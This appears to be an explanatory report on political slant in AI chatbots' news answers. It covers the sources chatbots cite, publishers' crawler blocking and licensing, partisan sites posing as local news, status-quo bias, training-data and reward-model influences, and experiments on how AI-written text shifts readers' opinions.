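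Cen told Kulp that developers could have a chatbot start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation develop, which would keep k low at first. To estimate k for today's chatbots, researchers could ask the same news questions from accounts with different political histories and have judges from both parties score the answers. They would need to repeat each question often enough to average out the noise. The Swedish test by Chalmers researchers did not cover how a user's history affects the answers, but Chalmers says they plan to study this.

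## Which news outlets chatbots read and cite

A chatbot can't answer a question about this week's events from its training data, so the slant of its answer depends partly on the web pages it finds. Most outlets that chatbots cite are mainstream and centrist or left-leaning. But in the months before the 2026 midterms, chatbots also cited partisan websites that imitate local newspapers.

### From a question to a list of sources

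When a voter asks about a Senate race, the model starts with what it learned about elections and politicians in training, then writes its own web searches. It reads some of the pages the search engine returns and links to a handful of those in its answer. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) calls this sequence the "voter information funnel", and slant can enter at each step.

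A model chooses its search terms before it sees any sources, and one that searches for "illegal immigrants" will probably find different outlets from one that searches for "undocumented migrants". The model also decides which subjects to look up. In Miyazaki and Thompson's data, Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely looked up polls and concentrated on positions. Which chatbot a voter uses could therefore affect whether they learn more about who is winning or about what the candidates want.

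The search engine then ranks the pages, and its ranking may already have a political slant. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025) found in *Search engines in polarized media environment* that both Google and Bing favoured left-leaning media before the 2024 US election, though how much depended on whether the search was about Democrats or Republicans. Choosing at random from such a list would produce mostly left-leaning citations, even if the chatbot itself had no political slant.

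Some publishers also block AI companies' software from their pages, which removes them from the list. Others write pages specifically for chatbots to find. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* points out that if people who understand the retrieval process have shaped the web, chatbots' answers will reflect their work.

Finally, the model selects which facts to use and which pages to credit. Its links are an incomplete record of that selection, so an audit of citations may miss some of the sources it used. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website in summer 2025. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) found that chatbots linked to Canadian news sites but rarely named the newsroom in the answer.

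### Three models compared with Google News

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' sources with those of a conventional news search. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war, US tariffs and abortion policy. They also searched Google News for the same topics and kept the top ten results.

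They measured diversity by counting the different outlets that each system returned on a topic. To measure how evenly a system spread its links, they used the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality:

G = sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × n² × x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of links to outlet i, n is the number of outlets and x̄ is the average number of links per outlet. The sum counts every pair of outlets twice. If four outlets get equal numbers of links, G is 0. If they get 1, 1, 1 and 7 links, G is 0.45.

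| System | Links | Outlets per topic | Gini index, all topics together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 19.8 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 15.2 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 13.1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,657 | 11.1 | 0.78 |

All three models returned fewer outlets per topic than Google News, although Gemini's difference could be due to chance. When the index was calculated topic by topic, only GPT-4o mini differed significantly from Google News in how evenly it spread attention, although the paper's summary states that language models in general spread it less evenly.

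A much larger comparison found instead that AI search products spread their citations slightly more evenly across websites than search engines do. Zhang, Ye and colleagues ran 55,936 queries through six AI search products, Google and Bing. The AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages per response, compared with 10.3 for the search engines. Of all the websites in the results, 37% appeared only in AI responses. The two studies may differ because many of these queries were about entertainment and sport, whereas Minici and colleagues asked only for news. Each answer may also draw on few sources while thousands of answers together reach more obscure ones. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about the news will still probably see fewer outlets than on a page of search results.

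Minici and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's labels to score each outlet's ideology from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), and adjusted for the topic and each link's position in the list. GPT-4o mini and Claude linked to outlets further right than Google News did, and Gemini linked to outlets slightly further left. The differences were small, at most about 0.2 points.

A model's sources can be further right than Google News's without being right of centre. Google News gave more prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian than the three models did, and Media Bias/Fact Check places both papers on the left. If a model replaced one in ten of its links to an outlet at −1 with links to an outlet at 0, its average would rise by up to 0.1 without adding any right-leaning sources. The outlets that GPT-4o mini and Claude chose may therefore have been more centrist than those on Google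 News. Confirming this would require each system's average distance from zero, but the paper reports only the gaps between systems.

Claude also linked more often than Google News did to official and campaigning organisations, such as the White House, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Their pages let readers see what an organisation said without a journalist's interpretation, but the organisation has its own reasons for saying it.

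The researchers repeated the test with prompts that described the reader as left- or right-wing, rich or poor, male or female, and young or old. None of these descriptions significantly changed which outlets the chatbots used. A chatbot may therefore get its news from the same outlets even when it adapts its opinions to a user's politics.

### The complaint about left-leaning sources

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, argues that most chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media. To illustrate this, Fox News asked chatbots for the latest news about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Days earlier, Fox had reported on offensive posts from his old Reddit account. Gemini mentioned only "scrutiny" of Platner's online past and cited a CNN video. ChatGPT reported that the posts were again a central issue in the campaign, but described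 Republicans' use of them instead of their contents. Claude cited an older Fox report and missed the new one, while Grok credited Fox's reporting. Google replied that it designs Gemini to give neutral responses that favour no ideology or candidate.

This was one question about one candidate, and Fox News was judging whether chatbots had used its own story. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) provides much better evidence. Yang analysed 366,087 citations from about 24,000 conversations that people had with 12 AI search models in spring 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet using the voter registrations of Twitter users who had shared its links, from −1 (shared mostly by Democrats) to +1 (shared mostly by Republicans), and counted scores between −0.33 and +0.33 as centre.

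| Company | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |

(The paper's text gives the centre shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then neither row adds up to 100%.)

The Media Research Center is right that the citations are lopsided. Left-leaning outlets outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 20 to 1 for Perplexity and almost 50 to 1 for OpenAI. But at least seven in ten news citations went to centre outlets. OpenAI's models relied especially heavily on two wire services, Reuters (22.8% of their news citations) and the Associated Press (12.2%).

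The number of outlets that count as centre depends on the cut-off. Yang's scale puts the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian in the centre, while Media Bias/Fact Check puts them on the left. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used the same audience scores as Yang and concluded that GPT models with web search tend to cite left-leaning sources with high credibility ratings. The most common score was −0.3, the score of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which Yang would have counted as centre. The citations lean left with either cut-off, but with a stricter one, most of them might no longer count as centre.

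The lean may come from the search results, since search engines favoured left-leaning outlets before chatbots existed. Yang describes an earlier comparison, with over 80,000 queries across 11 countries, in which a search tool built on GPT-4o was slightly less left-leaning than Google News. The lean may also come from a preference for outlets rated as reliable. Depending on the company whose models were tested, 90% to 96% of the news citations in Yang's data were to outlets that raters consider high quality, and a system that prefers such outlets will cite few right-leaning ones if raters score those lower. Conservative critics would reply that the raters are biased too. Settling that would require checking the accuracy of individual articles.

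The lean also varies between countries. In Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that 57% of an AI system's citations to rated Icelandic outlets went to those with right-leaning audiences. According to the paper, these ratings describe an outlet's audience, not the slant of the articles cited. The same is true of the American figures.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the outlets' political leaning and which answer people preferred, so user preferences give companies little reason to change their sources.

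### Licences and blocked crawlers

A chatbot's software usually needs a publisher's permission to read an article before the chatbot can cite it. Publishers use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may read their sites. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites research showing that the main AI companies followed these rules.

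A British study shows how much access to an outlet's content can affect whether chatbots cite it. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and examined over 2,500 links. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC, the country's most popular and trusted news source. The BBC has tried to block AI companies from its content, but Perplexity still cited it in 36% of answers and Google's AI Overviews in 52.5%. Gemini and AI Overviews, both Google products, may differ because publishers can block Google's AI crawler while allowing its search crawler, which brings them readers.

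The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, was ChatGPT's top source, appearing in 58% of answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. British readers who rely on ChatGPT would therefore see a left-leaning paper often and the main right-leaning ones rarely. The licence probably doesn't fully explain this, because the Guardian was also Gemini's top source, at 53%. Its free website may also help. With 100 queries, these percentages could be off by about 10 points, much less than the 54-point gap between the Guardian and the Telegraph. IPPR uses the results to argue for collective licensing, in which AI companies would pay a wide range of publishers.

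Across the news industry, blocking should push chatbots' sources away from politically neutral outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets in September 2025. They found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found more blocking in its sample, where about 75% of publishers had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

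Yang found that chatbots cite many neutral outlets and few right-leaning ones. Blocking can't explain this, because the pattern would be reversed if access alone decided which outlets chatbots cite. Blocking has a limited effect partly because fewer outlets block the separate crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question, and partly because of licensing. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, the Washington Post and Le Monde all admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. These papers include both left- and right-leaning ones, so licensing doesn't in itself favour one side, but a company that signed mostly with one side's papers could tilt its chatbot's sources without changing the model.

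### Different sources for the same Senate race

In the 18 days before the November 2026 midterms, Miyazaki and Thompson asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races every day. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model per race per day.

Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Some of that difference may be chance, since a model can find different pages each time it searches. A fair baseline would be the overlap between two answers from the same model. But the models differed consistently in the kinds of source they used. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site. More than half of its citations were to news, and it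 also used Wikipedia and polls. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

Among news outlets, GPT cited the Associated Press most, Claude cited Yahoo, Gemini cited the public broadcaster PBS, and Grok cited the New York Times. Yahoo republishes articles from many outlets, so a rating for Yahoo wouldn't show the slant of the articles Claude read. Campaign sites are obviously slanted, but a voter may want them as the source for a candidate's promises. If one candidate publishes detailed policies and the other publishes very little, an answer drawn from both sites would contain more of the first candidate's case.

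### Partisan sites that look like local news

Political groups in both parties run websites with names like those of local newspapers. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described a network of at least 51 such sites, including the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald. The sites mixed items about local sports teams and attractions with political stories that favoured Democrats.

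In September 2026, the company NewsGuard published an audit of how often chatbots cite partisan news sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions relating to 12 such sites, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source.

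ChatGPT cited the sites in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. These figures correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so each has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. ChatGPT probably cited the sites more often than Grok did, but the order of the chatbots in between is uncertain.

The 48.2% shows that chatbots often fail to filter out these sites when the sites have relevant content. It does not apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard built the prompts around these sites. NewsGuard also profits from concern about unreliable citations, because it sells ratings of news sources, including through a paid browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

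Journalists without that commercial interest have found similar problems. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The Washington Post tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-written election guide. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of election answers and Copilot in 75%, according to results quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

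Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, so the gap doesn't prove that the models were biased toward left-leaning material. The example of the Ballot Brief, which Werdmuller describes as the work of one right-wing operator, suggests that either side can get into chatbots' answers by producing pages that match voters' questions.

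Leaving out who runs a site matters because its name is designed to reassure readers. In research described by Columbia Journalism Review, more than a third of participants initially had a good impression of sites like these. Most had a negative impression by the end, often because they returned and saw that the homepage wasn't being updated. Someone who sees only the site's name in a chatbot's answer won't see the outdated homepage.

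### Why an outlet's slant may not match the answer's

Citing a partisan outlet doesn't make an answer partisan. A chatbot might use a party-funded site for the date of a debate, or quote its attack on a candidate alongside the candidate's reply. Even the outlet a chatbot cites most may reveal little about the slant of its answers. Grok cited the New York Times more than any other news outlet in the Senate study, yet about three-quarters of the Grok election answers that Forum AI's judges found slanted leaned right. The two tests used different questions and possibly different versions of Grok, but the contrast is a reason not to infer the slant of a chatbot's answers from the slant of its sources.

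An answer in careful, centrist language can also carry a partisan selection of facts. Suppose a senator's record includes ten important flattering facts and ten important unflattering ones. A site that supports the senator publishes nine of the flattering facts and one unflattering one, with plenty of praise. A chatbot reads only that site, removes the praise and picks five of its ten facts at random. The answer has a 50% chance of containing nothing unflattering. Every sentence could still be true and free of loaded words, so a judge that scored only the wording would rate the answer neutral.

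As with browser summaries, removing the loaded language would make the one-sidedness harder for readers to spot. To detect a slanted selection of facts, researchers would need to list the facts each campaign considers important and count how many from each list appear in the answer.

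## What in training and product design could produce these leanings

The choice of sources can't explain all the results of the earlier tests. Browser assistants softened articles that were already open, and chatbots argued against the death penalty without needing any recent news. The way companies train and instruct their models must partly explain why summaries are milder than their articles and why answers mostly fall left of the American centre.

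### Fewer words and more cautious words

The simplest explanation for milder summaries is that they are short. Cutting "disastrous" or "long-overdue" from an article usually removes no facts, so a model limited to 80 words will tend to cut such words first. If length were the only cause, longer summaries would keep more of the slant, and different models writing at the same length would soften an article about equally.

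The browser audit by Xia and colleagues only partly supports the idea that compression reduces slant. Longer articles were no more likely than shorter ones to lose their ideological slant, and Edge softened far more articles than Comet did. A researcher could test compression directly by having one model rewrite the same article in 50, 200 and 800 words. If even a full-length rewrite were milder than the original, something besides compression would have to be responsible.

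Another candidate is post-training, which may reward cautious language. In a common version of it, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r, that predicts what people would pick. They then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The mathematics in Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, implies that for two possible answers A and B, the adjustment approximates

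new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × (r_A − r_B))

where β sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write a hedged answer or a blunt one, and raters pick the hedged one 55% of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores is then about 0.2. After training, the model hedges 55% of the time if β is 1 and 73% of the time if β is 5. A mild preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model. The arithmetic is the same if raters pick the more left-leaning answer 55% of the time.

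Some evidence suggests that people prefer moderate text. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in a survey by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. If the people who rate answers for AI companies have similar tastes, reward models will learn to favour text that seems unslanted to those raters.

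*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores that seven open reward models gave to survey answers with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The models matched the opinions of people with more extreme political ideologies less closely than those of, for example, people with incomes under $30,000.

A reward model with no political preferences could also produce this apparent pull to the middle. On a question with four answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", such a model would give each answer 25%. On Elle's measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, it would score 0.97 against a moderate group that split 20–30–30–20 and 0.63 against a committed group that split 70–20–10–0. The idea that post-training makes political text cautious is plausible but so far has only indirect support. Summarising the same articles with an open model before and after post-training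 would test it directly.

### One model for customers of every party

A newspaper can make money by serving one side, but a company that sells the same chatbot to everyone risks losing customers whenever it offends either party. Early news agencies were in a similar position because they needed reports that papers of every party could print. The economics writer Noah Smith has compared chatbots to Walter Cronkite, who anchored the CBS evening news from 1962 to 1981, and the commentator Matthew Yglesias has compared them to network television. Eric Levitz has written on the same theme in Vox.

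Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and those that do need a very large market to recover the cost. In the survey, partisans on both sides rated unslanted answers as better, which suggests that moderation would sell. And if people who disagree about politics consult the same few models, they may at least start from the same account of what happened, which is less likely if some watch Fox News and others watch MSNBC.

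If commercial pressure explained how chatbots behave today, their answers would fall near the political middle of a company's customers. But respondents from both parties placed most models to the left of what they considered unslanted. Commercial pressure may be weaker than other influences, or companies may have misjudged where the middle is.

AI companies also mostly lack the conditions that kept network television near the centre. Broadcast frequencies were scarce, and stations had to follow the Fairness Doctrine. Social media had neither constraint, and its platforms took different political positions. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that Meta has sought to appear neutral, while Bluesky serves the progressive left and Truth Social serves Trump's supporters. The essay leaves open whether AI companies will compete on ideology or all try to look neutral. Nobody has isolated the effect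 of commercial pressure on a model's slant, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Critics of the Cronkite comparison reply that people who share a news source also share its errors. Suppose three newspapers each have an independent 10% chance of repeating a false official claim. All three will repeat it only 1 time in 1,000, so someone who reads all three will almost always find at least one that doesn't. If everyone relies on one model with the same 10% error rate, the claim goes unchallenged 1 time in 10. Real newspapers share wire reports and official sources, so the true gap is smaller, but competing newsrooms still catch some mistakes.

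A narrow consensus does harm even when the facts are right, because a source that stays between the two parties gives little room to views that neither party holds, and some views that later became mainstream started out that way. Having several AI companies helps only if their models differ enough that their answers cover different things.

### A preference for what already exists

Neutrality can also favour whatever policy is already in place. *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports an experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada in which chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when the prompt described it as already in place, and 34% when it described the plan as new.

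Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović wrote 24 policy dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one in which a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against it. When the staffer said the pause was existing policy and asked about repealing it, it advised keeping the pause. The researchers posed each dilemma in both versions, with trade-offs from 1% to 100%, and collected 28,800 answers from six chatbots.

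ScholarPeer also reports the gap as an odds ratio, which averaged 7.5 in favour of existing plans. The raw percentages imply a ratio of about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66), so the larger figure probably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between dilemmas. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so the tendency isn't limited to one company. Because the two versions differed only in whether the policy was described as already existing, this is good experimental evidence that the description changed the advice.

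Why the models lean this way is less clear. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate test in which models favoured inaction more than people did. They also tended to answer "no" even when the question was logically equivalent to one where "yes" was the better answer. In the turbine example, a chatbot that merely tended to say "no" would reject both the pause and its repeal.

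Chatbots may also treat a policy's existence as a reason to keep it, since somebody presumably weighed the arguments before adopting it and repealing it takes effort. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that in several tests, models favored the existing option only slightly when the prompt explained that the "existing" label was random and that switching cost nothing. A careful human adviser might respond the same way.

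A preference for the status quo can look like centrism because existing law is often a compromise. Suppose there is a carbon tax of $50 a tonne, which the left-wing party wants to raise to $100 and the right-wing party wants to abolish. A chatbot that advises against both changes seems to stand halfway between the parties. If the right-wing party then wins an election and abolishes the tax, the chatbot advises against reintroducing it. That is the right-wing party's position, although the model hasn't changed.

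A researcher could tell the two apart by varying whether the prompt describes a policy as already in place and checking whether the chatbot's position changes with the description. Tests that score answers only against current American politics can't distinguish them.

The preference also doesn't appear in every topic or task. The Waterloo researchers found no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty, which is still law in many American states, and the six models in the Swedish test tended to argue for whatever change they were asked to write about. The preference may matter most when a user asks whether to go ahead with something. That is a common question about policy, but most people don't ask for news that way.

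### What the training text contributes

The lean to one side may come from the text that models learn from. If a model learns to predict writing in which left-leaning arguments are more common, it should produce those arguments more often, even before any post-training.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined samples from six datasets used to train three families of open models. Well over 90% of the documents were neutral or had no political content. Among the rest, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the text used for the first stage of training, and 4.5 and 6.3 in two post-training datasets. The classifier used to label the documents missed left-leaning ones more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

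The study also measured how strongly the documents and the models supported eight kinds of policy, such as expanded welfare or restrictive migration rules. The average correlation between a model's stances and those in its training text was 0.88. In the one model family with data from every stage, the stances already leaned the same way before post-training.

Ceron and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish a cause. The stances in the four first-stage datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so one model's positions would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. We would expect these figures if training text mattered, but they can't show that changing the text would change the model.

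Better evidence of cause comes from research on state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments influence models through the news that ends up in training data. In the Chinese part of a large public training dataset, they found 3.1 million documents that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases.

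The researchers then continued training an open model, Llama 2, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers to Chinese-language prompts about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. This experiment shows that training text can change a model's answers, which a correlation alone can't establish. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, since text added at the end of training could have more influence than the same text scattered through a vast dataset.

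Answers from commercial models fit this explanation. For *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, Waight and colleagues had nine people compare Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing each answer's original language. The raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The figure was only 52.8% for questions about other countries, so the Chinese answers weren't just more positive in general. Across 37 countries, local-language answers were more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

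This slant can arise without anyone at an AI company choosing it, because some publishers publish a lot of text on the free web while others write less or block crawlers. The same thing could happen in the United States, where politically neutral outlets block OpenAI's training crawler far more often than partisan ones do, but nobody has measured how much that blocking affects a model's slant.

### What raters and reward models add

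Human raters could produce a political lean if they favored one side, or if the answers they liked for other reasons tended to come from one side. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested for a lean in three open reward models trained on human preferences. The models scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

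The researchers then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts and three sizes of model. They removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average than the right-leaning ones. The gap was usually bigger in larger models.

One possible reason is that left-leaning statements are more often accurate. That might apply to climate change, but left-leaning statements also scored higher on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values. On taxes, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5 wrote the left-leaning statements in a style that resembles factual prose. Fulay and colleagues found that simple word patterns in the fact collections mostly couldn't explain the result, and they left the cause open. The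 models are old and small, but the experiment still shows that a lean can appear without politically biased raters.

Christian and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A reward model is built from a language model and keeps some of its tendencies. In one example, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same human preferences, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model preferred variations of "Freedom". The researchers traced this difference to the original language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Two companies could therefore hire the same raters and end up with different values in their models. The result isn't direct evidence of a left or right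 slant, because love and freedom don't belong to opposing parties.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes much further and argues that the aims of post-training, such as avoiding harm, make a left lean unavoidable. Its argument is theoretical, and the evidence better fits the weaker claim that post-training may often push models left but doesn't have to. American respondents rated Google's models as close to neutral, and Grok has scored right of centre in several recent tests.

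Post-training can also create slants other than left or right, such as favouring one country over another. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and made each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral between countries. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from slightly disfavouring China before post-training to favouring it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

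In six of the seven model families, post-training shifted attitudes to China in the direction associated with the developer's home region. With so few families, that split could be chance, although a test that also used the size of the shifts found a statistically significant pattern. Post-training also widened the differences between countries in six of the seven families. That counts against the idea that post-training makes models uniformly cautious, but the models had to pick a side, so they couldn't hedge.

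These results seem to conflict with the state-media research, since Qwen was near neutral before post-training despite having learned mostly from Chinese text. But the tests differed, because Bladon and Bent asked about invented disputes and drew their main results from English prompts. When they prompted in Chinese, all seven models were slightly more favourable to China even before post-training, which fits the idea that Chinese text carries some slant.

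The post-training formula shows how both stages can matter. Suppose the training text makes a left-leaning answer twice as likely as a right-leaning one, and raters prefer the left-leaning answer 55% of the time. With β at 5, the odds rise from 2:1 to about 5.5:1, so the model gives the left-leaning answer about 85% of the time. That share would be 67% with the training text's effect alone and 73% with the raters' preference alone.

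### What developers choose

Developers decide which text to train on, what to tell raters and what instructions to give the finished product. Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of these choices. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's home region affects its training data, languages and moderation rules at once.

Instructions are the easiest design choice to study because researchers can change them without retraining the model. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked models to take a neutral stance, respondents saw less slant in the answers. Instructions are therefore one of the best-supported causes of slant, and they could explain why two products built on similar models lean differently.

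Grok is the best-known attempt to steer a chatbot's politics. Elon Musk promised to make it politically neutral and has often attacked what he calls "woke" AI. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that hasty changes led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and adopt various extreme views in 2025. Yet in the survey from late that summer, Americans rated its answers as the most left-leaning of any major model's. Musk's stated aim evidently hadn't overcome the other influences on Grok's answers to ordinary policy questions.

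A developer can change a model's politics, but the model may not end up with the slant the developer announced. Tests in 2026 mostly placed Grok further right, but they differed too much from the 2025 survey to show whether xAI's later changes worked. In the Washington Post's test, half of the answers from Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing platform Gab, were purely left-leaning.

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

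Several of these values apply to political subjects, where they could conflict. Faithfulness to intent is a reason to write a one-sided essay for a user who asks for one. When a user asks whether immigration should fall, honesty is a reason to report what the evidence shows about wages or crime, while human agency is a reason to leave the final judgement to the user. Harm minimisation could introduce a political lean if a model counted the harm from deportations more readily than the harm from weak enforcement, or the reverse.

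A rule such as "present both sides" is easier to check than a general value, but a model can follow it mechanically and produce false balance. Relying on the model's judgement may avoid that problem but give more influence to whatever leanings it picked up from its training text and raters. Researchers could get a first indication of which effect is larger by putting the same political questions to OpenAI's models from before and after the revision, provided they can account for everything else that changed between the models.

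## What readers take from AI news and whether its accuracy earns trust

Readers don't automatically adopt the slant of AI text. In experiments so far, ordinary AI text has changed opinions a little, while chatbots that openly argue a case have changed them much more. Centrist text can also be wrong. How often AI news is wrong depends heavily on whether the software is summarising an article it already has or searching for an answer.

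### How far AI text moves opinions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two historical events. These were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 student campaign for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Some participants read Wikipedia's accounts. Others read accounts that GPT-4o wrote in response to either a plain request or instructions to use a liberal or conservative framing. All the accounts were factually accurate.

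Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

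All three differences were statistically significant but small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of GPT-4o's plain account would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia's about 54% of the time. The average was already on the liberal side of the scale's midpoint, 3, and it was further to that side among readers of the plain AI account. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether GPT-4o made people more liberal or Wikipedia made them less so.

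The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative framing clearly moved only conservatives. The plain account had no significant effect within any of the three groups, and a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect. But if it had no effect in any group, it would have none overall, so either the overall difference of 0.10 points arose by chance or the groups were too small to show the effect. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error within each would be about 0.16 points, which is larger than the overall difference.

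This study tested history, not news, and the researchers deliberately chose little-known events. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm views on them. By the same logic, AI news should influence opinions about an obscure new bill more than opinions about abortion.

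Summaries above search results can also shift readers' attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one moved about a quarter of a standard deviation toward its side. People who saw opposing summaries for the same search could therefore end up about half a standard deviation apart.

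Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. The benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who trusted AI or knew little about the issue. These summaries were all one-sided by design, so a typical search summary probably has a smaller effect.

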